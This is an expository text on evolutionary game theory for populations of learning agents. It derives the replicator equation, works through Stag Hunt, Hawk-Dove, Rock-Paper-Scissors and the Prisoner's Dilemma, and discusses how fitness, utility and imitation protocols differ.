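# Evolutionary game theory for populations of learning agents

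## Games in populations and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games with each other, and in which strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, especially fighting. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists later applied it to markets, social norms and learning machines. Its central idea is that a strategy's success depends on which strategies the rest of the population uses, so the spread of any one strategy changes how well all of them do. For example, an aggressive animal does well among timid ones but badly among other aggressive ones.

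In the original theory, an animal inherits a strategy, keeps it until death and passes it to its offspring, so only the make-up of the population changes. People and computer programs that learn from reward change their strategies without being replaced, based on how well their past behaviour has worked. How much of the theory still applies to them is partly a technical question, and any answer has to start from the biological version.

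### Games, policies and population states

A game consists of players, a list of actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table called the payoff matrix. Its rows are one player's actions, its columns are the other player's actions, and each cell gives both players' payoffs for that pair of actions. In a symmetric game both players have the same actions and face the same matrix, so each cell needs only the row player's payoff. The mathematics leaves open what payoffs measure. In biology they measure reproductive fitness, the expected number of offspring, while for a learning agent they measure utility, which is how well the outcome serves the agent's preferences.

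Players can also randomise. An agent's policy, which game theorists usually call a "mixed strategy", is the list of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. A pure strategy is a policy that puts all the probability on one action.

To get from two players to a population, the standard assumption is random matching: the population is very large, and each individual plays against opponents drawn at random from it. All an individual needs to know about the others is then the population state, the share of each action in current play. Write xⱼ for the share of action j and aᵢⱼ for the payoff of action i against action j. The expected payoff of action i is

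fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

and the population average, f̄, is the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all the actions.

A policy and a population state are easy to confuse because both are lists of probabilities that add up to one. If a third of all play is aggressive, a third of the animals may always attack while the rest never do, or every animal may attack a third of the time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described both cases and noted that their mathematics is the same for both. A random opponent could not tell them apart either. But individuals that learn do so from their own policies and experiences, which differ greatly between the two populations.

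### Inherited strategies and evolutionary stability

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) is the founding paper of the field, and it examines why animals of the same species so rarely fight to kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer don't attack an opponent that has turned away. The accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species. Maynard Smith and Price investigated whether it could benefit the individual.

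They simulated contests between animals that each inherited one of five strategies and kept it for life. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time saved. Every dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged 80 against "Mouse", which flees at the first dangerous move. But Hawk averaged −19.5 against another Hawk, while Mouse averaged 19.5 against a Hawk. Mice therefore do better in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, and the population will not stay that way. "Retaliator", which fights harmlessly unless attacked and then hits back, did much better. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, and no other strategy averaged more than that against them.

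Maynard Smith and Price wanted a general name for a strategy that can hold a population in this way, and the nearest existing idea was the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own policy. In a single population playing a symmetric game, it is a policy that is a best reply to itself. If E(p, q) is the expected payoff of policy p against policy q, then p is a Nash equilibrium when E(p, p) ≥ E(q, p) for every alternative q.

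Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition to guarantee that a population resists deviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the example of a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first action and 1 each otherwise. A population that always chooses the second action is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone deviant still gets 1. But two deviants who meet get 2 each, so the deviation can enter the population at no loss and then take over.

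An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a Nash equilibrium that meets a second condition. If another policy q earns as much against the equilibrium policy p as p earns against itself, so that E(q, p) = E(p, p), then p must earn more against q than q earns against itself, so that E(p, q) > E(q, q). A small group of mutants playing q then always earns less than the residents playing p. Every strict Nash equilibrium, where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, is an ESS.

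Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no rival did better, but it narrowly fails the formal definition given later in the same paper. Retaliators and Mice never attack one another, so every pairing of the two has a payoff of 29.0 and Mice can drift in. Maynard Smith and Price recognized that once Mice exceed about 7 per cent of the population, a type that occasionally tests its opponent with an attack overtakes Retaliator as the most common. The case for restraint still holds, since that type also fights mostly by harmless means.

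### Deriving the replicator equation

An ESS is a static concept that identifies populations that resist invasion, but not whether or how a population reaches that state. Taylor and Jonker modeled how a population changes over time. They assumed that each individual uses one pure strategy throughout its life, that offspring copy their single parent exactly, and that payoff is the rate at which an individual adds to its type's numbers.

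Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i and N the size of the whole population, so that xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Each type grows in proportion to its payoff:

dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ

Adding this up over all types gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = f̄N

The share xᵢ is a ratio of two growing quantities, so the quotient rule gives its rate of change as (dnᵢ/dt)/N − (nᵢ/N²)(dN/dt). Substituting the two growth laws leaves

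dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

which is the replicator equation. A type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Reproduction is only one way to arrive at it: the same equation comes out of certain rules for copying other people, and, by a result of Börgers and Sarin that *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes as pioneering, out of one simple rule for individual learning.

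Under the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation includes no mutation or invention. A constant added to everyone's payoff, such as a common death rate, cancels out, so only differences in payoff matter. With two actions, if x is the share of the first, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), so the direction of change depends only on which action currently has the higher payoff.

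*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) collects the links between the replicator dynamics and Nash equilibrium, known in the field as the folk theorem. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the equation, and every strict one attracts nearby states. Any stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is any state that a population converges to after starting with all types present. None of these statements can be reversed. For example, a population with only one type is always at rest, however low that type's payoff, because no other type is present to grow.

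An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) always attracts nearby states, but a state can attract its neighbours without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give a three-strategy example in which a group of deviants, mixing two of the strategies in the ratio 18 to 17, earns more on average than the residents, so the resident state is not an ESS. But one of the two deviant types earns much more than the other, so the ratio shifts as soon as the group starts to grow, and the population spirals back to the resident state. The deviants could keep their advantage only by sharing payoffs to hold the ratio fixed.

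### Three games

Three small games cover most of what can happen. Their payoff matrices follow *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024), a simulation study of large learning populations, published in a journal as *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each cell is the payoff to the row player.

**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
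| Stag | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hare | 1 | 1 |

Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a hare or a stag. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, and a hare is worth 1. Catching a stag requires both hunters and is worth 1.5 to each, so a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

If x is the share of Stag in the population, Stag earns 1.5x on average and Hare earns 1. Stag therefore grows only when x is above two-thirds. At 60 per cent it earns 0.9 and shrinks; at 70 per cent it earns 1.05 and grows. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both strict Nash equilibria, and both are evolutionarily stable. The state at exactly two-thirds is a Nash equilibrium as well, but the smallest push sends the population away from it. So history decides the outcome, and a population can stay at 1 each for good with 1.5 each on offer. (Bouteiller and colleagues let the stag be worth any amount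 s above 1, which puts the threshold at 1/s.)

**Hawk-Dove**

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The Hawk-Dove game reduces animal conflict to two strategies. Two Doves share the food, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Hawks injure each other.

Let x now be the share of Hawks. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability x and a Dove with probability 1 − x, so it earns −2x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 4x on average. A Dove earns 0 from Hawks and 1 from Doves, so it earns 1 − x on average. The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 4x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/3 and a payoff of 2/3 for both.

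The population moves back towards one-third Hawks when the share is higher or lower. With 20 per cent Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.2 and a Dove 0.8, the average is 0.88, and the replicator equation gives dx/dt = 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.88) = 0.064, so Hawks increase. With 50 per cent Hawks, a Hawk earns 0 and a Dove 0.5, the average is 0.25, and dx/dt = 0.5 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.125, so Hawks decrease. This process does not maximise the average payoff, which is 2/3 at equilibrium but would be 1 in a population of only Doves.

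The policy "Hawk one time in three" is also an ESS, but showing this requires the second condition. Hawk and Dove both earn 2/3 against this policy, so every possible mutant does as well against it as the residents do, and the Nash condition alone does not rule out invasion. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability m, the resident policy earns 3(1/3 − m)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind, which is positive for every m other than 1/3.

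A fixed pair of players has two more equilibria, in which one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Random matching within one population rules these out because no player has a fixed role. The population can still reach one-third in two ways, either by splitting into pure Hawks and pure Doves or by everyone randomising. Maynard Smith and Price found the same ambiguity in a contest of endurance and concluded that a stable population must either be genetically mixed or consist of individuals who vary their behaviour.

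**Rock-Paper-Scissors**

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. It isn't an ESS, because a mutant that always plays Rock does as well as the residents. Both earn 0 against the equilibrium policy and 0 against Rock.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average payoff is always zero, which simplifies the replicator equation. The growth rate of Rock's share equals the share of Scissors minus the share of Paper, and likewise for the other two. If Rock is common, Paper rises, then Scissors, then Rock again. The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. As a result, the population circles the equilibrium forever on a closed loop. Averaged over one full loop, each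 action has a share of one-third.

Loops like these depend on the population changing smoothly. Taylor and Jonker studied a three-strategy game whose paths are almost closed but spiral slowly inwards to an ESS. When they replaced continuous growth with separate generations, each step overshot the curve a little and the ESS was no longer stable. Learners also move in steps, so step size may also affect their outcomes.

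### What a reinforcement learner is

A reinforcement learner is an agent that improves its behaviour by trial and error. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each available action. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was for that agent, and adjusts the policy so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. It can do this without any information about the payoff matrix, or even about whether it is playing a game. Much of the vocabulary of game theory translates directly into that of reinforcement learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) provides a dictionary, in which the game theorist's mixed strategy is the learner's policy.

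The learning rate is the size of the adjustment after each reward. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe it, for learners that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, as the extent to which new experience overwrites old. In a one-shot game the update is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

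where α is the learning rate. Suppose an agent in Hawk-Dove values Hawk at 0.5, plays it, runs into another Hawk and receives −2. With α = 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.25. With α = 0.5 it falls to −0.75, and one bad fight has outweighed everything the agent had learned before. Other learners keep no estimates and shift their action probabilities directly, but they too have a step size. At a learning rate of zero the agent would keep its first policy for life, as Maynard Smith and Price's animals did.

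## What fitness means when agents learn

When agents learn, the terms of the replicator equation can refer to different things, even where the equation still holds. The share xᵢ no longer has to be a proportion of animals, and the payoff fᵢ no longer has to be their number of offspring. According to the International Society for Artificial Life's *Evolutionary Games*, two things can drive behavioural change in a large population: differences in birth and death rates, or decision rules that individual agents apply. Which one is meant makes a large difference to what the payoffs measure, and so to how the population's behaviour changes, but writers often leave this open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so deliberately when it derives the replicator equation, on the ground that the choice makes little difference at that level of abstraction.

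### Who changes, and where new behaviour comes from

When half of all play is Hawk, the share of Hawk falls. Among animals that inherit their actions, it falls because Hawks leave fewer offspring than Doves. Among learners, it falls even if everyone survives and no one has offspring, because individuals who got hurt choose Hawk less often.

Bouteiller and colleagues call change in a population extrinsic when it happens through the replication and death of agents that do not learn, and intrinsic when the agents' own learning and preferences drive it. For learners, they redefine "fitness" as how far an agent can expect to achieve its own objective, whatever that is. This does no harm in simulations without births or deaths, but it gives the same name to reproductive success and success at an objective, and one can rise while the other falls.

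In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik argues that the usual contrast between reasoning agents and evolving organisms is overdrawn, because animals adjust their behaviour too. One of her examples, from the biologist Joan Roughgarden, is of two birds that share a nest. If one guards while the other forages, the guard gets a payoff of 4 and the forager, which runs more risk from predators, gets 2. If both guard, the young go hungry and each parent gets 1. If both forage, the nest is unprotected and each gets 0. Selection on a fixed trait, "guard" or "forage", ends with one sex always guarding and the other always foraging. Birds that respond to each other within a season could instead take turns and average 3 each. In that case, evolution may have produced a system of signals and bargaining, and the birds would arrive at their division of labour through experience. Potochnik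 accepts that a model may leave out learning to isolate selection, but she objects when readers conclude from such a model that the animals don't learn.

New behaviour also arises differently in evolution and in learning. Mutations occur regardless of whether they raise fitness, and selection acts only on the variants that mutation supplies. Under the replicator equation, an all-Hawk population in the Hawk-Dove game gets −2 per contest and stays all Hawk until a mutant Dove appears. Among Hawks, a reinforcement learner that plays Dove one time in a hundred gets 0 instead of −2 on that occasion and shifts towards Dove. An agent that knows the payoff matrix can work out that Dove would get 0 without trying it. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, calls this last process belief learning, in which the agent forms a belief about what others will play and calculates the payoff from each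 action.

Reinforcement learning is only partly "guided". The learner tries Dove before it has any idea of Dove's payoff, so its exploration is as undirected as mutation. The payoff then guides its adjustment, which benefits the individual that made the trial. Pure imitators are more like the animals because they can copy only what somebody is already doing, so a population of imitating Hawks likewise has no way to start playing Dove.

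### Offspring and utility

The economist Ingela Alger points out that if people understand their situations and choose how to act, then natural selection has not given them an automatic response to every situation. Something else must guide their choices, and economists usually assume that it is preferences. Preferences, by definition, need not have anything to do with survival or having children. Alger and colleagues (2020) explain that economists call a person altruistic if their utility puts a positive weight on someone else's material well-being, and spiteful if the weight is negative.

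A small altruistic weight can reverse the direction in which a population moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the material payoffs to the row player are, for example:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector, so defecting always pays more. But if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

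Suppose first that these numbers are offspring and that individuals inherit their actions. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The defector earns 1 + x more, which is always positive, so cooperation dies out. For example, with half the population cooperating, cooperators earn 1.5, defectors earn 3 and the average is 2.25, so dx/dt = 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375.

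Now suppose that the same numbers are money, and that the players are learners who value their own payoff plus a times the other player's. Their utilities are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + a |

Cooperating is better against a defector when 5a > 1 + a, which means a > 1/4, and better against a cooperator when 3 + 3a > 5, which means a > 2/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant, or better whatever the other player does, once a exceeds 2/3. With a = 0.7, the top row of the table becomes 5.1 and 3.5, and the bottom row 5 and 1.7. When half the population cooperates, cooperators have an average utility of 4.3 and defectors 3.35. The replicator equation then gives dx/dt = 0.5 × (4.3 − 3.825) = 0.2375, so the share of cooperators now rises instead of falling, even though the state and the material payoffs are the same as before.

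Any rule that reliably moves an agent towards the action with the higher expected utility will lead these agents to cooperate, whether or not it follows the replicator equation. In practice, though, the learners have to observe what the other player received, or their reward cannot include it. The advantage of cooperating also shrinks from 1.8 when everyone else defects to 0.1 when everyone else cooperates, so learners with imprecise estimates could easily miss it when nearly everyone cooperates.

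A weight a between 1/4 and 2/3 gives a mixture of cooperation and defection. At a = 0.5, cooperating is better against defectors and defecting is better against cooperators, as in the Hawk-Dove game. The two actions have equal utility when two-thirds of play is cooperative.

A lone defector among the learners with a = 0.7 collects 5 while nearly everyone else gets 3. If payoffs were offspring, that defector's type would multiply. A learner who experiments with defection values the result at 5, compares it with the 5.1 from cooperating, and goes back. (Whether selection would eventually weed out the altruistic preference itself is a further question, about a slower process.)

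The weight can be negative too. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits laboratory experiments that Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran between 1959 and 1962. Their subjects often chose options that lowered their own payoff but lowered an opponent's more. A modeller who assumes that utility equals the payoffs set by the experimenter would misjudge such people.

Some researchers would dispute that utility and fitness differ in this way. Sterelny (2010) contrasts economic models of people with human behavioural ecology, which treats humans as maximisers of fitness rather than utility. If people generally acted to maximise their reproductive fitness, the two measures would rank actions alike and the distinction would rarely matter. Schulz (2014) distinguishes utility from fitness using adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they can get. A hunter who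 can never catch a stag may stop wanting one and become more satisfied as a result, but still have the same expected number of children.

Even where utility and fitness give the same ranking, their magnitudes mean different things. In biology, a type with twice the payoff grows twice as fast because the payoff measures growth. Utility has no similar link to how quickly a person changes a habit. Grüne-Yanoff points out that modellers have to choose particular imitation or reinforcement rules to recover the proportionality. He quotes the economist Tilman Börgers, who observed that other imitation rules are just as plausible and produce processes unlike any in biology.

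### Whose payoffs must be comparable

The replicator equation subtracts the population's average payoff from each strategy's payoff, which makes sense only if everyone's payoffs are in the same units. Counts of offspring meet this condition, but biologists still have to decide what to count. R. A. Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios, for instance, needed a count of grandchildren, because parents with more sons and parents with more daughters can have equally many children. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019) use measurement theory to examine what makes one measure of fitness more meaningful than another. Once biologists have chosen a count, though, they can compare it directly across animals.

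Utility has no unit shared across agents. In standard theory, utility numbers record one person's preferences, and multiplying them all by ten or adding five to each doesn't change those preferences. Suppose two agents play Hawk-Dove at its equilibrium, where each earns 2/3, and the modeller rewrites the second agent's utilities on a scale ten times as large. If the agents are reinforcement learners, the second agent's preferences don't change, because it compares only its own actions with each other. At most it learns faster, which a smaller learning rate undoes. If the agents instead imitate those who earn more, the first agent compares its own 2/3 with its neighbour's 6.7 and has a reason to copy the neighbour only because the modeller changed the scale.

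Grüne-Yanoff turned this into a dilemma for social scientists in 2011 and restated its main steps in later work. Reproduction is a poor account of how norms spread. Most people live well above subsistence, so following a norm has no clear effect on survival. It is doubtful that children inherit anything as complex as compliance with a norm, and norms can change far faster than generations do. Social scientists therefore need some other way for strategies to multiply. If people copy those who do better, the model requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and it is hard to say what such a comparison means. If each person weighs only their own options, the model no longer needs that comparison, but then people are simply choosing, and it is doubtful that the model still describes natural selection.

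Robert Sugden, an economist who brought evolutionary stability into the study of social conventions, took the second course in 1986. He reinterpreted the evolutionarily stable strategy as a comparison between one player's expectations of different actions, which the player updates with experience. He acknowledged that "my concept of utility is quite different from the Darwinian concept of fitness", and that learning from experience is quite different from natural selection. *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) reproduces the passage.

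One way to keep imitation is to let people compare something visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests money, slices of cake or land, which have a common unit and which people can be assumed to want more of. It adds that this severely limits the problems the theory can address. Another way is to argue that members of one species should have similarly structured utilities because they share an evolutionary history. *Intraspecific Economics* (2025) finds that argument unconvincing as it stands, because cultural learning shapes human minds and shared ancestry alone does not make them alike. But it argues that an account of how genes, culture and technology evolve together can save part of the evolutionary approach.

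The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants natural selection to explain human institutions, but much less serious for someone modelling reinforcement learners. Each learner needs only a consistent scale for its own payoffs, and the modeller gives up only the claim that the process is natural selection.

### Timescale

The replicator equation doesn't specify how long a unit of time lasts. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, a unit is roughly a generation. For the simplest learning rules with a small learning rate α, it is about 1/α rounds of play, so for an agent with α = 0.01 that plays a hundred times a day, a unit is about a day. Grüne-Yanoff notes that conventions in small groups can emerge or change within days.

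This gap lets a model of learning hold genes fixed, because the mix of inherited traits hardly changes while the learners settle down. But learning can be slow. In stochastic fictitious play, a form of belief learning, agents track how often others have chosen each action and give a slightly noisy best reply. The economist Joel Sobel remarked that the long-run predictions of such models are relevant only to cockroaches, since every other form of life would be extinct before the system reached its limit. A long-run result about learners should therefore be checked for how many rounds it takes.

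### Is social change itself a selection process?

There is an argument that the whole contrast is superficial, because learning and culture are natural selection in another medium. Richard Dawkins gave it its best-known form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he proposed the "meme", a unit of culture such as a tune or a custom that spreads from mind to mind. "Universal Darwinism", also Dawkins's phrase, is the more general thesis that Darwin's theory applies to anything with the right structure. Applied to games, the argument has four premises:

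1. Selection occurs wherever there is variation, copying and a difference in how well the variants get themselves copied. It does not require genes.
2. Behaviours vary, and people copy them from one another.
3. Some behaviours spread more than others because of their own features.
4. The payoffs in a game measure how well a behaviour spreads.

A population of learners is therefore a population of competing behaviours, and the replicator equation describes them for the same reason it describes animals.

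The claim that selection needs no genes is the easiest to accept, because biologists themselves came to describe heredity in terms of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* traces the idea to George Williams, who in 1966 called genes "cybernetic abstractions". If a gene is a piece of information, a recipe might be the same kind of thing.

Copying is the first problem, because people who pick up a recipe or a norm usually work out what someone else was trying to do and then produce their own version. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whom Grüne-Yanoff cites, concluded that something other than copying is going on, and this may change a practice in ways that copying alone would not. A defender can reply that genetic copying makes mistakes too, and that selection works so long as copies resemble their originals more than they resemble anything else.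 That reply works for random mistakes but fails when the mistakes all lean the same way. If most people who learn a clumsy greeting smooth it into the same neater one, the neat greeting becomes common even if it is copied no more often than the clumsy one.

A similar objection is that learners often change their behaviour on purpose, whereas mutations are undirected. Universal Darwinists can answer that selection requires variation but that its source is irrelevant, since a breeder who deliberately crosses two plants still selects among the offspring. This defends the use of the word "selection", but the more of the improvement an inventor makes before anyone copies the invention, the less the copying explains.

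Memes are harder to identify than genes. Grüne-Yanoff complains that the concept of a meme leaves unclear what counts as the same meme and how much of culture memes cover, and notes that Dawkins admitted as much. A defender might say it is unfair to make too much of this, since geneticists did useful work for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. But those geneticists could use breeding experiments to tell when two animals carried the same gene, and memes have no equivalent test.

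The fourth premise matters most for game theory. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1994 that people with inconsistent preferences will sometimes be wrong and so lose out to people who are always right, and that evolution selects against memes that inhibit their own replication. This argument shifts from what is good for the person to what is good for the meme, and the two can differ. A chain letter, for example, spreads very well but does nothing for the people who forward it. If payoffs mean numbers of copies, behaviours with higher payoffs spread by definition, and predicting which ones will spread still requires finding out what makes people copy them. If payoffs mean utility, the claim that behaviours with higher payoffs spread is not true by definition, but it holds only for people who switch in response to utility. In both cases the explanation lies in the rule by which people switch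 behaviours, and calling the behaviour a meme adds little to it.

Reinforcement learners pose a further problem because they don't copy other agents. Selection can instead be described as happening inside the agent, among its possible actions. This is mathematically sound, and Bouteiller and colleagues describe a single learner this way, as a population of abstract players that never learn. But the agent's own preferences determine which of those players win, so the description still depends on utility.

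The selection reading fits firms better, because bankruptcy removes a firm from the population. Mailath (1998) applies the term "evolutionary" to the common informal argument that market forces will drive out any firm that fails to maximise profits. But a firm that sees bankruptcy coming and avoids it by copying a rival's prices has survived by learning.

Economists adopted the biological theory without much of this discussion. Sugden later criticised their "evolutionary turn", and Grüne-Yanoff counts him among those who found it odd that nobody protested. Theorists had spent years basing game theory on what rational players know, and evolution now replaced that foundation. Grüne-Yanoff argues that they had little to lose, because evolutionarily stable strategies are Nash equilibria, so economists could keep the older concept and change only its justification. Many then wrote of "social"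 or "cultural" selection without specifying what replicated, or how.

Grüne-Yanoff concludes that learning and natural selection share little or no causal structure. In his view, it is a mistake to infer that they are alike because one equation fits both. He illustrates the mistake with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either animal. The German magazine that printed it in 1892 jokingly asked which animals are most similar and answered "rabbit and duck", as if fitting the same drawing made them alike.

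That conclusion doesn't affect the mathematics, because the equation's links to Nash equilibrium hold for anything that obeys it. Whether behavior spreads through learning or inheritance does matter when someone intervenes. A cash bonus for cooperating can change what learners do within days, but it changes the mix of inherited traits in a population only if the money leads recipients to have more children.

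### Two hard cases

Some processes combine features of both kinds of change. Suppose people learn a habit that lowers their birth rate, such as putting off children for the sake of a career. If children simply took after their parents, differences in births would shrink the odds of finding the habit (the ratio of people with it to people without it) by about 1 per cent a year. Suppose also that people like the habit, and that adoption alone would raise the odds by about 5 per cent a year. The two effects combine into

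dx/dt = (0.05 − 0.01) × x(1 − x)

where x is the share of people with the habit. Starting from 10 per cent, the habit reaches half the population in about 55 years. Without adoption it would have fallen to about 6 per cent.

The habit spreads because it raises utility, even though it lowers reproductive fitness throughout. A believer in memes would call it fit because agents copy it often. These statements conflict only if "fitness" has a single meaning. Population size cancels out when the replicator equation is written in shares, so the calculation doesn't show whether the population is shrinking, and a habit can approach 100 per cent of a population that is dying out.

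Copying a successful neighbour is harder to classify. It looks like reproduction, because a second individual now has the successful one's behaviour, and it cannot bring back a behaviour that has disappeared. But the copier survives, changes its behaviour within its lifetime and responds to its own view of what success is. Bouteiller and colleagues' contrast does not settle the classification. The change is intrinsic because it comes from within persisting agents, yet Bouteiller and colleagues group "imitation of the fittest" with the rules inspired by biology.

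In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying success can spread either defection or cooperation, depending on whether learners compare money or utility. When half of the learners with a = 0.7 cooperate, defectors earn an average of 3 in money and cooperators 1.5. Learners who copy richer neighbours therefore take up defection, even though every one of them would prefer to cooperate whatever the others did. If they could observe each other's utility, and if their utility scales were comparable, they would see an average of 4.3 for cooperators and 3.35 for defectors, and would copy the cooperators.

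How players make the comparison matters, as well as what they compare. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) proves that copying can produce the replicator equation in the deterministic limit even when players compare only their latest payoffs and not their averages. Modellers often treat fitness-based and imitation-based rules as interchangeable, but Wu, Bauer and colleagues challenge that practice for finite populations in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*.

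## From individual switching rules to population equations

Whether copying successful agents leads to the replicator equation depends on whom an agent looks at, what it compares and how readily it switches. Game theorists specify these details in a revision protocol. For every pair of actions i and j, the protocol gives the rate at which an agent playing i switches to j, given the current payoffs and the population state. This definition doesn't refer to genes or offspring, so it covers a commuter who tries a colleague's route to work as well as a bird that dies and is replaced by another bird's chick.

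Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, names two assumptions behind the approach, inertia and myopia. Inertia means that agents reconsider their actions only occasionally, perhaps because the game is one of many things they have to attend to. Myopia means that they respond to present conditions without forecasting what others will do. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. If most agents change slowly, an action that does well today will probably still do well next week, so forecasting would gain an agent little.

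### Inflow minus outflow

Each agent gets opportunities to switch strategies at random moments, on average R times per unit of time, independently of the other agents. At each opportunity, an agent playing i switches to j with probability rᵢⱼ/R, where rᵢⱼ is the rate in the protocol, and otherwise keeps playing i.

In a population of N agents, Nxᵢ of them play i. During a short time dt, their clocks ring about NxᵢR dt times, and about Nxᵢrᵢⱼ dt of those rings lead to a switch from i to j. The clock rate R has cancelled out. Adding up the arrivals at action i, subtracting the departures and dividing by N gives

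dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼrⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

This is the mean dynamic. Any protocol can go into it, and the population equation comes out by algebra.

### The replicator equation from copying

Helbing proposed the protocol known as pairwise proportional imitation in 1992. An agent whose clock rings picks another agent at random and compares payoffs. If the other agent earns more, the first copies its action with a probability proportional to the gap. If not, it changes nothing. Since the chance of meeting a j-player is xⱼ, the switching rate is

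rᵢⱼ = xⱼ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊

where the brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative number counts as zero. Putting this into the mean dynamic gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊

For any pair of actions, at most one of the two brackets is above zero, because agents only ever copy in one direction. Whichever it is, the first bracket minus the second equals fᵢ − fⱼ. So

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

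The shares xⱼ add up to one, and the sum of xⱼfⱼ is the population average f̄, which leaves

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This works without any agent knowing the population average, because each agent compares itself with one other agent it meets at random, and the average arises across these meetings.

We can check this with the Hawk-Dove game. When half the population plays Hawk, Hawks earn 0 and Doves earn 0.5. A Hawk meets a Dove half the time and copies it at rate 0.5, so each Hawk switches to Dove at rate 0.25. Since Hawks are half the population, their share falls at 0.125 per unit of time, the same rate as when payoffs were numbers of offspring.

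The derivation uses expected payoffs, but it also works for real agents, who see only the result of one encounter. If one agent has just received X and the other Y, then [Y − X]₊ − [X − Y]₊ equals Y − X for any X and Y. Averaged over many meetings, the net flow therefore still depends only on the difference in average payoffs, so a population of players who compare only their latest payoffs, as in Fontanari's proof, can follow the replicator equation.

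### Other imitators, same equation

An agent can also copy without comparing anything. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, it looks only at its own payoff. The lower that is, the more likely the agent is to give up its action and take that of a random other agent, however badly the other is doing. The rate is rᵢⱼ = (K − fᵢ)xⱼ, where K is at least as high as any payoff in the game. The mean dynamic becomes

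dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(K − f̄) − xᵢ(K − fᵢ) = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Under imitation of success, the agent ignores its own payoff and copies whomever it meets with a probability that rises with the other's payoff. The rate is rᵢⱼ = xⱼ(fⱼ − L), where L is no higher than the lowest payoff. Now

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − L) − xᵢ(f̄ − L) = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The constants drop out and the replicator equation is back both times. What differs is the amount of switching underneath. With half the population playing Hawk, K = 2 and L = −2, the flows per unit of time, as shares of the whole population, are:

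| Protocol | Hawks becoming Doves | Doves becoming Hawks | Net change in Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Imitation of success | 0.625 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

For the same net movement, the dissatisfied agents switch seven times as often as the proportional imitators, and the imitators of success switch nine times as often.

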